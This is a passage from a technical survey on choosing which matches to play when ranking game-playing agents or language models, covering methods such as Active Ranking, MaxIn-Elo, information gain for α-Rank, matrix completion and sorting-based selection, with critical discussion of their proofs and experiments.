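Active Ranking does not assume that one rating per agent can explain the results, so it also works when agents form cycles. Heckel and colleagues prove that when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, an algorithm that uses it can reduce the number of matches needed by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that win rates stay away from 0 and 1.

Having few unknowns gives a Bradley-Terry model little advantage here, because Active Ranking needs to estimate only n average scores. The model also doesn't remove the hardest uncertainty, which is whether an agent near the boundary belongs in the top k. If the rating of an agent just outside the top k were raised until it was just inside, the ratings would still form a valid Bradley-Terry model, and only the predictions for that agent's own matches would change. The evaluator can therefore rule out the higher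 rating only by playing that agent, and the number of matches needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the agent's rating and the boundary.

The result does not apply when matches are nearly deterministic. If the better agent always wins, ranking becomes ordinary sorting, and a sorting-based method can find the best agent in about n log n matches. Active Ranking needs about n² log n because it uses many matches to measure precisely how often each agent beats a random opponent.

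Simulations with ten agents agreed with the theory. Heckel and colleagues compared Active Ranking with two methods that rely on stronger assumptions to find the best agent. Active Ranking needed fewer matches unless some win rates were very close to 1. When they replaced a share of the Bradley-Terry win rates with random numbers, Active Ranking remained accurate, while the other methods needed many more matches and often chose the wrong agent.

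Goldberger and Rudi later found a case where their Bradley-Terry algorithm needed fewer matches than Active Ranking and SEEKS, a method that eliminates agents by comparing them with one near the boundary. They drew up to 100 ratings at random between −5 and 5 and looked for the top k with an allowed error of 1%. This result is consistent with the theorem, because a rating gap of 10 gives the stronger agent a win rate above 99.99%, which is outside the range the theorem covers.

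### Dueling bandits for the top of an Elo table

Yan and colleagues designed their rule, MaxIn-Elo, to find the agent with the highest Elo rating. It starts with a batch of random matches and then updates the ratings in batches, with steps like those of classical Elo. An agent x remains a candidate for first place as long as

rₓ − r_y + γuₓᵧ > 0

for every other agent y. Here uₓᵧ measures how uncertain the rating difference is, given who has played whom, and γ sets how cautious the rule is. The next match is between the two candidates with the largest u. Weak agents soon stop being candidates and then get no more matches.

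Yan and colleagues prove that total regret over T matches grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. However, the proof assumes that the best agent leads the second by more than a threshold that grows with T. For four agents and 100 matches, the threshold is over 400 units on the Bradley-Terry scale, or about 70,000 Elo points. The guarantee therefore does not apply to any realistic set of agents, and the evidence for using the rule comes from its test results.

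Yan and colleagues tested MaxIn-Elo on six games rated with ordinary Elo, and it ranked the true best agent first in four. In the other two, the best agent's reciprocal rank averaged about 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means first place every time. A second version uses multidimensional Elo, which gives each agent extra numbers that can represent cycles. It found the best agent in all but one of six games with cycles, the exception being Blotto. But Yan and colleagues ran each test only five times and chose each run's settings by how highly they ranked the true best agent, which an evaluator could not do in practice. They also acknowledge that the method is not designed to find the top k agents.

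### Leaving out unnecessary or expensive pairings

In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) look for a Condorcet winner, an agent that beats every other agent more than half the time. The Condorcet winner may not have the highest average win rate. For example, an agent that beats every other agent 51% of the time is a Condorcet winner, but an agent that beats it 49% of the time and all the others 90% of the time has a higher average.

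They found a Condorcet winner in every set of language-model comparisons they checked, although some sets also contained cycles. In one set of votes on image tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat three models that formed a cycle: Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

If a Condorcet winner exists, a single opponent that beats an agent is enough to rule that agent out. The evaluator can therefore choose the cheapest convincing opponent for each. Let d(p, ½) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a win rate of p and an even match, which is the information one match gives against the claim that the two agents are equal. If agents m and n cost c_m and c_n per match, the best opponent for ruling out m is the one that beats it with the largest value of

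d(p, ½) / (c_m + c_n).

Gharat and colleagues give an example in which agent 1 beats agent 2 in 63% of matches and agent 3 in 65%, and agent 2 beats agent 3 in 60%. At equal prices, the best plan gives 57% of the matches to agents 1 and 2, 43% to agents 1 and 3, and none to agents 2 and 3. If agent 1 costs four times as much as the others, using agent 2 to rule out agent 3 is cheaper, so the plan gives 37% of the matches to agents 1 and 2, 63% to agents 2 and 3, and none to agents 1 and 3. By their formula for the minimum cost, this saves about 4%, or about a third if agent 1 costs 19 times as much.

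The evaluator can skip matches between agents 1 and 3 only by assuming that a Condorcet winner exists. If agent 3 beat agent 1, the three agents would form a cycle, which the evaluator could detect only by playing that pairing. The algorithm does not know the true win rates, so it also plays every pairing at least about √t times in t matches, or about 100 times in 10,000.

On four sets of Chatbot Arena data, taking prices into account reduced the average cost by only 2.4% to 5.9%, and the confidence intervals with and without prices overlapped in every case. The stopping rule made more difference. A version that chose matches the same way but used a simpler stopping test, based on confidence intervals, reduced the average cost by a further 4% to 48%.

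Goldberger and Rudi found the same problem when identifying the top k. Their algorithm treats the choice of matches as a game between a designer, who divides the matches among all pairings, and an adversary, who picks the pair across the top-k boundary that is hardest to separate. As the allowed error shrinks to zero, the expected number of matches approaches the theoretical minimum. But at an allowed error of 1%, the stopping threshold can be so strict that other methods finish sooner, even when the designer knows the best division from the start.

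*Cost-Aware Optimal Pairwise Pure Exploration* (2025) allows some options to take more resources to sample than others, but it samples one option at a time instead of matching two. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* counts how many times a rule must wait for results before choosing more samples, which matters to evaluators who run many matches in parallel. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) combines finding the best agent with keeping regret low. Its bound depends on the most evenly matched pair in the whole field, so two nearly equal weak agents can make it very loose.

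### Guarantees, prior knowledge and computing cost compared with Bayesian rules

The error guarantees of ResponseGraphUCB and Active Ranking hold for every payoff matrix that meets their conditions. A conclusion with a Bayesian probability of 90% is correct 90% of the time only on average over matrices drawn from the prior, so the probability can mislead an evaluator whose prior is wrong.

The stronger guarantee requires more matches. ResponseGraphUCB with Hoeffding intervals needs 50 matches for each agent to tell one that always wins from one that always loses. A Bayesian evaluator who starts by treating all win rates as equally likely would need seven for each, even after dividing the same 10% chance of error equally among the 900 comparisons.

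Bayesian rules also make it easier to use what the evaluator already knows. If a new model is a small update of an old one, the prior can give it a similar rating. ResponseGraphUCB and Active Ranking have no way to include such a guess, although they can use known facts such as the symmetry of a game.

Bandit rules usually need less computing than rules based on information gain. After a match, ResponseGraphUCB updates one average and its interval and rechecks the comparisons that involve that line-up. MaxIn-Elo's work per match grows with the square of the number of agents but not with the length of the match record, whereas ASAP's grows with both. Yan and colleagues tested a rule based on information gain about α-Rank only on the four-agent game, because each choice required computing α-Rank 80,000 times. But Goldberger and Rudi's bandit rule has a stopping test that takes on the order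 of k(n−k)n² steps, and they suggest running it only occasionally on large problems.

A bandit rule's guarantee also requires a budget large enough for the intervals to separate. If the budget runs out first, as it did in the soccer test, the evaluator has estimates but no guarantee that the ranking is correct. A Bayesian evaluator would still have a probability for each possible order.

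## Information gain for α-Rank, where agents can beat each other in a cycle

ResponseGraphUCB keeps sampling until it has settled every comparison on its list, even those that cannot affect the result. αIG, the method of Rashid and colleagues, instead measures information gain about α-Rank itself, so the evaluator plays the match that should leave the least uncertainty about the true α-Rank. This favors matches that could complete or break a cycle at the top over matches between clearly weak agents, which add almost no information about α-Rank.

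### From payoffs to α-Ranks

The evaluator begins with a Gaussian process, which for a finite payoff matrix is a joint Gaussian belief about all its entries. Each entry has a mean and a variance, and the covariances show which payoffs the evaluator expects to be similar. In the basic version, the entries are independent with a mean of 0.5. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, a win for G1 in its first match against G2 raises the mean of M(G1, G2) from 0.5 to 0.83 and cuts its variance to 1/3.

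This is a crude model of win rates. Before any matches are played, it gives a 62% probability that a given win rate is below 0 or above 1, and it uses the same noise level for one-sided and close pairings. Impossible win rates do little harm when α is infinite, because α-Rank then depends only on which agent in each pairing is more likely to win.

No simple formula gives the probability of each α-Rank under this belief, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling. They repeatedly draw a complete payoff matrix from the belief and compute its α-Rank from the random walk described earlier. The estimated probability of an α-Rank is the share of draws that produce it.

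Four agents have 32 possible α-Ranks if there are no exact ties. In four of these, one agent beats all the others and has all the weight. In another four, three agents beat each other in a cycle and all beat the fourth, and each of the three has a third of the weight. In the remaining 24, no agent or group beats all the rest, and the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in some order. If each pairing is equally likely to favour either agent, the entropy of the belief about α-Rank is 4.375 bits.

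### The loop and its cost

To choose the next match, αIG works through every entry of the payoff matrix:

1. Draw an imagined result for the entry from the current belief, including noise.
2. Update the belief about the payoffs as if that result had occurred.
3. Draw many payoff matrices from the updated belief and compute the α-Rank of each.
4. Estimate the entropy of these α-Ranks.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for other imagined results and average the entropies.

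The evaluator then plays the entry with the lowest average. It doesn't need to subtract that average from the current entropy, because the current entropy is the same for every entry.

For random four-agent games, Rashid and colleagues used 10 imagined results per entry and 500 matrices per result. The matrix has 16 entries, so choosing each match took 16 × 10 × 500 = 80,000 computations of α-Rank. If one computation takes a tenth of a millisecond, each choice takes eight seconds, which adds little to a 40-minute chess match but a lot to a game that finishes in seconds.

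Playing the chosen entry many times before choosing again reduced the computation per match. In the random games, each chosen entry was played 100 times, which works out at 800 computations per match. In a game with eight agents, each choice took 320,000 computations and was followed by 500 matches, or 640 computations per match. However, the rule can't react to a surprising result until the block of matches is over.

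The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of agents. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) shows α-Rank applied to 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at different stages of training. Choosing one entry of that matrix with the same sample sizes would take 15.7 million computations, each on a larger matrix. A focused rule could still help a great deal here, because six of the 56 versions had nearly all the weight, with the highest at 0.39, and those six form only 15 of the 1,540 pairings.

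### Two ways to estimate the entropy

The simpler version of αIG estimates entropy with a histogram. It rounds every weight to two decimal places, counts how often each α-Rank appears among the sampled matrices and computes the entropy of those frequencies. If all the weight is on G2 in 900 of 1,000 matrices and on G1 in the other 100, the estimated entropy is 0.47 bits.

A histogram tends to underestimate entropy because it leaves out possible α-Ranks that don't appear in the sample. The other version uses the NSB estimator, named after Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, which corrects for these missing α-Ranks and is meant for small samples. It needs an upper limit on the number of possible α-Ranks. Rashid and colleagues used 2^(n(n−1)) for n agents, which is 4,096 for four agents and about 72 quadrillion for eight.

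That limit is much too high because it counts each pairing twice, as though i could be the favourite against j while j was also the favourite against i. Counting each pairing once gives a limit of 64 for four agents, still twice the true number, and about 268 million for eight. NSB did poorly in the eight-agent game, which Rashid and colleagues attribute to the crude limit. They add that αIG does not need accurate entropies as long as it can identify the entry with the lowest entropy. A histogram that underestimates every entry's entropy by a similar amount can still pick the right one.

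### Why αIG counts each imagined result 100 times

In theory, step 2 should update the belief once for each imagined result. In all their experiments, Rashid and colleagues instead repeated the update 100 times for each result, because a single update barely separated the entries.

Suppose that, late in the four-agent game, G1 and G2 have had 255 matches for each of the two entries between them, the results match their true averages, and everything else is settled. The probability that G2 is better is then 94%, and the entropy is 0.31 bits. One more match would reduce the entropy by about 0.0003 bits on average. With 20 imagined results and 1,000 matrices for each, the settings used for this game, the random error in the entropy estimate is about 0.007 bits, or 20 times the reduction the evaluator is trying to measure.

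Updating 100 times on the same imagined result makes its effect visible, but typically moves the estimate much further than 100 real matches would. Real results would vary, and their average would stay close to the current estimate, typically moving it by about 0.02. A hundred copies of one result typically move it by 0.20, because they all push in the same direction. The average updated probability that G2 is better then drops from 94% to 68%, whereas under Bayes' rule it would stay at 94%. The score that αIG minimised in the experiments is therefore a heuristic rather than the expected entropy from which Rashid and colleagues derive the method.

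### The Wasserstein alternative

Rashid and colleagues also tried a rule, αWass, that picks the match expected to change the belief most, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest total work needed to turn one probability distribution into another. The work of moving probability from one α-Rank to another is the probability moved multiplied by the distance between the two α-Ranks. The distance between two α-Ranks is half the sum of the absolute differences between their weights.

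Entropy takes no account of how different the possible α-Ranks are. When the belief is split evenly between two α-Ranks, entropy gives the same value to resolving the split whether they are G1 alone and G2 alone, or G2 alone and a three-way cycle that includes G2. αWass gives more value to resolving the first split, because the distance between the α-Ranks is 1 in the first pair and 2/3 in the second. Entropy also does not register a reversal. If a result changed the probabilities of G1 and G2 from 80–20 to 20–80, the entropy would still be 0.722 bits, but the belief would have moved by 0.6.

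An evaluator can use a different distance. Rashid and colleagues suggest Kendall-tau distance when only the order of the agents matters, but they did not test it. Such a rule would resemble KG-Tau but would not stall the same way, because αWass responds to any change in the probabilities.

In the late stage described above, 100 copies of an imagined result lower the entropy from 0.31 to 0.26 bits on average, and the expected Wasserstein distance is 0.31. With 20 imagined results, both averages have a random error of about 0.08, which is larger than the drop in entropy but much smaller than the Wasserstein distance. Rashid and colleagues saw this pattern when they compared the scores at a similar stage. After five matches for every entry, both rules clearly favoured the entries between G1 and G2. After 250 more matches for those entries, only αWass still separated them widely from the rest.

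The paper describes αWass as taking much less computation because it doesn't need to estimate entropy accurately. The experiments, though, used the same numbers of imagined results and sampled matrices for both rules.

### Four agents and eight

Rashid and colleagues tracked three measures of error as the matches accumulated. The first is the probability, under the current belief, of any α-Rank other than the most likely one, and the second is the probability of any α-Rank other than the true one. The third is how often the α-Rank of the average payoff matrix is wrong. All three fell at similar rates in the four-agent game. This similarity matters because an evaluator who does not know the true α-Rank can compute only the first.

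In the four-agent game, αIG mostly matched G1 against G2, while ResponseGraphUCB split its matches between that pairing and the pairing of the two equally bad agents, but αIG reduced the error only slightly faster. Both did clearly better than the rule based on information about the payoffs, which amounts to a round robin.

The structure of the game limits how far a better rule could reduce the number of matches. Once ResponseGraphUCB has settled the four one-sided pairings, two remain. If it plays these equally often, half of its later matches are useful, so no rule could cut the number of matches by much more than half.

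The eight-agent game has three good agents and five bad ones, and it leaves more room for improvement. Each good agent always beats every bad one, and the bad agents are equal. Among the good agents, G2 beats G1, G1 beats G3 and G3 beats G2, each in 55% of matches, so the true α-Rank gives each of them a third of the weight. If the evaluator is wrong about which agent is stronger in exactly one of these three pairs, one agent appears to beat both of the others and gets all the weight. If it is wrong about all three, the cycle runs in the opposite direction and the α-Rank is still correct.

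Information gain also helps to choose among the good agents' pairings. Suppose the evaluator knows that the good agents are on top but nothing about their order. Four α-Ranks are then equally likely: G1 alone, G2 alone, G3 alone and the cycle. Learning for certain that G2 is the favourite against G1 reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. Settling G2 against G3 next would gain 1 bit on average, because G2 would be the sole winner if it were the favourite in that pairing too. Settling G1 against G3 instead would gain only 0.5 bits. ResponseGraphUCB treats the two pairings alike, because it only checks whether each comparison is settled.

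When only the close pairings remain, three involve good agents and ten involve bad ones. If ResponseGraphUCB divided its matches evenly among these pairings, it would use 77% of them on the bad agents. In the experiment, it did use a large share of its matches on the bad agents, while αIG and αWass concentrated on the good ones. αWass and the histogram version of αIG both clearly outperformed ResponseGraphUCB in this game.

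### Adding what the evaluator already knows

In another test on the eight-agent game, Rashid and colleagues encoded two facts as covariances in the Gaussian process. The payoffs of the two agents in a pairing add up to 1, and all payoffs are equal within each of three blocks: good against bad, bad against good, and bad against bad. One match between a good agent and a bad one therefore updates the belief about all 15 such pairings. Together, the facts reduce the 28 unknown win rates to four, three among the good agents and one for good against bad.

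ResponseGraphUCB has no prior, so it received the prior knowledge as copied results. After each real match, it also recorded the opposite result for the reversed entry and the same result for the other entries in the block. With the prior knowledge, αIG and αWass needed fewer matches than without it, and their advantage over ResponseGraphUCB was larger. Copied results can't help ResponseGraphUCB finish comparing the bad agents, because those agents' true payoffs are equal.

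Few evaluators would know in advance which three agents belong together at the top and which five are interchangeable, because knowing this already solves much of the ranking problem. An evaluator might more realistically know that a new model is a small update of an old one, but Rashid and colleagues did not test a prior of that kind.

### Random games and the limits of the tests

The third set of tests used four-agent games with random payoffs between 0 and 1. Results had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, cut off at 1 unit from the true payoff. The histogram version of αIG outperformed ResponseGraphUCB on all three measures. This is better evidence of a general advantage than the results from the two games with good and bad agents, because the random games were not built to contain irrelevant ties.

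All the games are small and artificial, with at most eight agents. Rashid and colleagues also chose the settings using information an evaluator would not have. They tried seven values of δ for ResponseGraphUCB and kept the one whose average payoff matrix gave the true α-Rank for most of the run. The chosen value was 0.4 in the four-agent game, 0.05 in the eight-agent game and 0.3 in the random games, so no single value suited them all. For αIG and αWass, they tried up to six combinations of prior variance and noise variance. In the games with good and bad agents, they chose a noise variance of 0.5 for αIG, twice the maximum variance of a win/loss result.

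The version of ResponseGraphUCB in these tests also used narrower confidence intervals than the version with the proven guarantee. Its Hoeffding intervals used δ directly, without dividing it among all the comparisons and all the times the rule checks them. This made it faster, so this difference did not bias the comparison against it.

The error graphs leave out uniform sampling. Rashid and colleagues explain that they had no reasonable value to compute for it, but their third measure requires only average results, which any selection rule produces. The payoff-information rule is the nearest substitute in the graphs. The omission matters little if random choice performs like a round robin, though random choice spreads the matches less evenly.

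α-Rank remains in use, including for larger games than these. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) ranks 16 game-playing algorithms with it, including in games for four players. There are 65,536 ways to assign 16 algorithms to four seats, and the paper reduces this to 3,876 combinations by ignoring who sits where. With 10 imagined results and 500 matrices for each, αIG would need about 19 million computations of α-Rank to choose one of them.

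αIG and ResponseGraphUCB both treat varying results as noisy measurements of one fixed payoff. *α-Rank-Collections* (2022) considers settings where the payoff itself varies, for example because players value the same outcome differently. An analyst then wants to describe that variation too. Averaging the payoffs would give a precise α-Rank for an average case that may never occur.

### What the proofs cover

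Rashid and colleagues prove two results about how the error shrinks as the number of matches T grows. Both assume that any two payoffs differ by at least Δ. If every estimated payoff is within Δ/2 of its true value, every comparison is correct, and so is the α-Rank.

Taken literally, this assumption excludes every game in which the two win rates of a pairing add up to 1, because each agent then has the same payoff of 1/2 against its own copy. In the single-population form, the argument only needs M(i, j) and M(j, i) to differ by Δ in every pairing. Both games with good and bad agents fail even this weaker condition, because their bad agents are equal. The proofs also assume that no result is further from the true payoff than the noise level σ. With the noise variance of 0.5 used for αIG, σ is 0.71, but an upset in a 90–10 pairing is 0.9 away from the true payoff.

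The first result is about the rule that maximises information about the payoffs. The probability that the belief gives to wrong α-Ranks is at most

T × e^(−c(Δ²T)^(1/3))

for large T, where c is a positive constant that depends on the game and the prior. This goes to zero, but very slowly. With four agents, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.5 and no pairing closer than 55–45, the explicit bound stays above 1, and so says nothing, until about 140 billion matches. A simple Hoeffding argument for the same round robin gives a meaningful bound on the chance of a wrong α-Rank after about 11,000 matches. The weakness is therefore in the general theorem about Gaussian processes behind the proof, and not in the sampling.

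The second result covers a rule that chooses all T entries together to maximise the information about α-Rank. Its proof builds on the first:

1. A round robin is one of the possible plans for T matches, so the best plan yields at least as much information about α-Rank.
2. By the first result, a long enough round robin leaves almost all the probability on one α-Rank, so little entropy remains.
3. The best plan therefore also leaves little entropy, which is possible only if one α-Rank has nearly all the probability.

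This result shows only that the belief becomes certain, whereas the first result guarantees correctness for every payoff matrix under its assumptions.

Step 1 fails for αIG as Rashid and colleagues run it, because they choose the best next match without comparing whole sequences. The total information from their matches could therefore be lower than from a round robin. A greedy rule can miss two matches that are useful only in combination, and it may keep missing them. The planned rule also fixes the whole schedule before the first match, whereas αIG responds to results. Rashid and colleagues depart further from the theory by counting each imagined result 100 times. They offer the theoretical result only as some justification for using information gain.

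### Filling in the payoff matrix instead

αIG needs a belief about every entry, and with independent entries it learns nothing about a pairing until the two agents meet. Du, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion*, start from the observation that similar agents tend to get similar results against everyone else. The payoff matrix may then have a low rank r, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same r basic rows. An evaluator can play a random selection of pairings, use a standard algorithm to fill in the missing entries and compute α-Rank from the completed matrix.

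They prove that on the order of n × r × log n entries are enough for n agents and rank r. For 1,000 agents and a rank of 2, that is about 14,000 entries out of a million, before multiplying by an unknown constant. When results are noisy, their theorem also requires repeating each chosen pairing a minimum number of times. The formula for that minimum includes a factor that exceeds 10²² for only ten agents, so it is of no practical use for deciding how many matches to play.

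Many real payoff matrices do not have a low rank. Du and colleagues report that the matrix for 888 policies from the StarCraft II program AlphaStar has full rank, as does the matrix for 880 tic-tac-toe policies. Blotto, with 1,001 policies and a rank of 50, comes closer to the low-rank assumption. A full-rank matrix can still be close to a low-rank one, and Du and colleagues approximated the AlphaStar matrix with a rank of 32. On selected real games with noise-free results, their method needed 60% to 80% fewer entries.

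They compared the method with ResponseGraphUCB on random games with noisy results and 10 to 200 agents. They generated these games with a rank of 5 and gave the method this rank, which an evaluator would normally have to guess.

Rowland and colleagues had already tried matrix completion on their soccer game. They completed tables of win rates, odds and the logarithms of the odds (log-odds), and the log-odds generally led to the smallest ranking error. Under the Bradley-Terry rating model, each log-odds value is the difference between two ratings, so the table has a rank of at most 2. A table of somewhat higher rank can also represent cycles. Rowland and colleagues concluded that bandit rules may suit evaluators who can play every line-up at least once, and that completion may suit those who can't.

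Completion reduces the number of pairings to play but does not make a close pairing easier to decide. When α is infinite, filling in 49% instead of 51% reverses the favourite and can change the whole α-Rank. The two approaches could complement each other. Rashid and colleagues mention that Bayesian matrix factorisation, which represents the belief with a few numbers per agent, could replace the Gaussian process, but they did not try it.

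### Earlier sampling rules for equilibria

Game theorists faced the same sampling problem before α-Rank existed, when they were trying to find a Nash equilibrium. A profile is a choice of one strategy for each player, and its regret is the most that any player could gain by changing strategy alone. A Nash equilibrium is a profile with zero regret.

*Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games* (Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2008) describes two sampling rules from 2003. Expected value of information, or EVI, samples the profile that should most reduce the error of the chosen equilibrium. Like the knowledge gradient, it gives a positive value only to samples that might change the current choice. EVI took too much computation for large games, so a faster substitute, ECVI, favours samples likely to confirm the current choice. Jordan and colleagues point out that ECVI tends to keep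 sampling safe profiles, so it can settle permanently on a poor answer.

Their own rule, information-gain search (IGS), estimates the probability that each profile has the lowest regret. It samples the profile expected to change these probabilities the most. It measures the change by Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over the profiles that differ from the sampled one in one player's strategy. αIG is similar, but its probabilities are for complete α-Ranks instead of single profiles.

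One test of the rules used a supply-chain trading game with five strategies and 35 profiles, where a real simulation took nearly an hour per data point. To save time, the test used earlier estimates as the true payoffs and added artificial noise at two levels. IGS found profiles with lower regret than ECVI did at both levels.

IGS compared less favourably with minimum-regret-first search, a much simpler method that explores outwards from the profile that looks most stable so far. In this test, minimum-regret-first search sampled every profile it visited 30 times. IGS did better for most sample sizes when the noise had a standard deviation of 3.75 million, but the two were about equal when it was 10 million. The extra computation for information gain therefore brought no clear benefit in the noisier setting, which more closely resembles matches between nearly equal agents.

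Picheny, Binois and Habbal (2016), in *A Bayesian optimization approach to find Nash equilibria*, combined a Gaussian process with a rule that picks the evaluation expected to leave the least uncertainty about the equilibrium. The method closely resembles αIG and is meant for games whose payoffs take a lot of computation to evaluate. On synthetic games, it reliably found equilibria with far fewer evaluations than classical derivative-based methods.

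The choice between these rules depends on the solution the evaluator wants. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) leaves αIG and ResponseGraphUCB out of its experiments because neither is designed to reduce exploitability, the amount an opponent could gain by playing the best response to an estimated equilibrium. It uses IGS as its information-gain baseline instead.

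## How much adaptive choice saves over uniform sampling

Adaptive choice can save only the matches that uniform sampling uses on pairings whose result is already clear or cannot affect the answer. If the evaluator estimates each win rate separately and one close pairing decides the ranking, adaptive choice can reduce the number of matches by at most a factor equal to the number of pairings. That factor is 3 for three agents and 4,950 for a hundred, so adaptive choice can save much less when there are few agents.

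### When savings are large and when they are small

With a rating model the limit is lower, because a match between two agents also gives information about the others. The saving depends largely on how far apart the agents are. If the ratings are spread evenly across 400 Elo points, random pairings have an average Fisher information of 0.21 per match. A match between equally rated agents has 0.25, so always choosing close pairings would give only about 1.2 times as much information per match. If the ratings span 7,000 points, most random pairings are one-sided. The average falls to 0.024, and choosing close pairings would give about ten times as much.

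Noise reduces the savings from adaptive choice, as a narrow spread of ratings does. When luck decides most matches, every pairing is nearly even, so none is much more informative than another. Jayasinghe and colleagues found that the noise level can also change which adaptive rule is best.

Adaptive choice usually saves more matches when only the top of the ranking matters, because the evaluator can stop matching agents that are clearly too weak. If equal gaps separate the agents and the evaluator wants the full order, no agent can be dropped early, and the bounds of Heckel and colleagues imply almost no saving.

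Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, measured the gain from adaptive choice when finding the best of ten language models. They took real prompts and answers and simulated 10,000 human votes per run with a reward model, a program that scores answers. Under uniform sampling, the confidence intervals correctly identified the best model in 38% of 200 runs. An adaptive rule raised this to 52% with the same estimator. It used about 90% of its votes on pairings with at least one model that had not yet been confirmed or ruled out as the best, and chose the remaining pairings at random.

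A very small budget may run out before a cautious adaptive rule has excluded any comparisons. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) compared active ranking, which uses confidence bounds to choose comparisons, with simply counting wins. The two methods were almost equally accurate at budgets of 8 to 256 comparisons. Many pairs stayed unresolved, so active ranking could skip few comparisons.

Uniform sampling catches up when there are enough judgments. *Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology* (Mohammadi and Ascenso, 2023) compared random pairing, a Swiss-style tournament and four information-gain rules on judgments of image and video quality. In the full design, 15 people judge every pair, which takes 1,800 judgments for 16 images. With 10% of those judgments, the information-gain rules generally produced scores that correlated above 0.9 with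 those from the full data. Three of them, ASAP, Hybrid-MST and Hodge-active, did better than random pairing and the Swiss system, but Crowd-BT did not. With 35%, or 630 judgments, the correlation was close to 1 for most methods.

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern for choosing which test questions to give to which language models. When ranking four models with a budget equivalent to 20 questions per model, its adaptive method put about 0.75 pairs out of six in the wrong order on average, compared with 1.1 for random choice. On the noisiest of the nine measures, random choice was slightly better. The adaptive method's advantage shrank as the budget approached the full set of questions.

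Large parallel batches reduce the saving because the evaluator must choose the whole batch before seeing any of its results. Two batches can still be enough if the first is small. In the earlier game with two good agents and two bad ones, uniform sampling took 4,428 matches to find the best agent. A first batch of 48 matches, eight per pairing, would settle the four one-sided pairings. A second batch of 730 would complete the 738 matches between the good agents, bringing the total to 778, a saving of 82%. If the first batch has 2,000 matches instead, each pairing gets about 333 and the good agents need about 405 more. The total is then 2,405, and the saving drops to 46%.

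### Sorting as a selection rule

*Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2017) uses Quicksort, an ordinary sorting algorithm, to choose matches. Quicksort picks one agent at random as the pivot and plays every other agent against it once. It then splits the other agents into those that beat the pivot and those that lost to it, and sorts each group the same way.

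If the better agent always wins, sorting needs on the order of n log n matches to find the full ranking, while random pairing needs on the order of n². Two neighbours in the true ranking have the same results against everyone else, so only a match between them can establish their order. Random pairing therefore has to include all n−1 neighbouring pairs. With 100 agents, a random 90% of the 4,950 possible pairings would still miss about ten of the 99 neighbouring pairs. Quicksort would finish after about 650 matches on average, because its early matches split the agents into stronger and weaker groups, and agents in different groups don't need to play each other.

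Upsets make sorting less reliable because one wrong result against a pivot can permanently put an agent in the wrong group. To bound this error, Maystre and Grossglauser assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the gaps between neighbouring ratings are random, with the same average 1/λ throughout the ranking. Under these assumptions, one run of Quicksort still takes on the order of n log n matches for n agents. On average, it leaves each agent at most 2λ(λ+1) places from its true position, regardless of n.

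When λ is 5, an average gap of 35 Elo points, that bound is 60 places. This is hardly better than a random order in a field of 200, where a random order misplaces agents by about 67 places on average, but it is a strong result in a field of 10,000, where the average is about 3,300. The bound is also pessimistic, since the error in simulations grew roughly in proportion to λ rather than to its square.

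A second theorem shows that combining the orders from many runs puts nearly every agent in exactly the right place using on the order of λ²n log⁶ n matches, compared with n² for random pairs. This is an advantage only in enormous fields. Ignoring constants and using natural logarithms, log⁶ n is larger than n for fields from 4 agents to about 24 million. The evidence for sorting in practice therefore comes from experiments.

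The assumption about gaps also makes the field wider as agents are added. At 35 points per gap, 200 agents span about 7,000 Elo points, and choosing close pairings helps a great deal in a field that wide. If the same 200 agents spanned 400 points, neighbours would be two points apart, the better one would win 50.3% of their matches, and sorting would help far less.

For practical use, Maystre and Grossglauser run the sorting algorithm repeatedly until the budget runs out. They then discard the orders it produced and fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the match results by maximum likelihood. In simulations, this fit was more accurate than combining the orders, although the theorem covers only the combined orders.

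### Repeated sorting against information gain

One study compared repeated sorting with random pairing and three adaptive rules. Uncertainty sampling picks the two agents with the closest estimated ratings. One Bayesian rule maximises expected information gain about all the ratings, and the other uses the expected change in the belief about the two agents in the match. The study fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each rule's results.

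On 200 artificial items with λ = 5, every adaptive rule was much more accurate than random pairing at any budget. The Bayesian rules were the most accurate throughout, uncertainty sampling was almost as accurate, and sorting was slightly worse.

The second test used 5,000 people's preferences among 100 kinds of sushi. These preferences need not follow the Bradley-Terry model. From about 1,000 comparisons onwards, sorting was as accurate as the Bayesian rules. Uncertainty sampling became progressively worse relative to the other methods because it repeatedly sampled a small set of pairs whose two items were hard to rank.

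The third test simulated votes on 6,120 animated images, with ratings fitted to real votes. The Bayesian rules took too much computation to run. Mergesort, another sorting algorithm, needed about half as many comparisons as random pairing to reach the same accuracy. After a million comparisons, random pairing had 23% more error than Mergesort and 14% more than Quicksort. Adaptive choice can also do much worse than random pairing. A version of uncertainty sampling that saved computation by comparing each image only with its neighbours in the current ranking ended with more than five times as much error.

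These are the times that each rule took to choose one match on a 12-core server:

| Rule | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 0.05 s | 0.5 s | 11 s |
| Expected information gain | 0.3 s | 40 s | over 10 hours |
| Expected change for the two agents | 0.9 s | 71 s | over 10 hours |
| Quicksort, Mergesort or random | under 0.00001 s | under 0.00001 s | under 0.00001 s |

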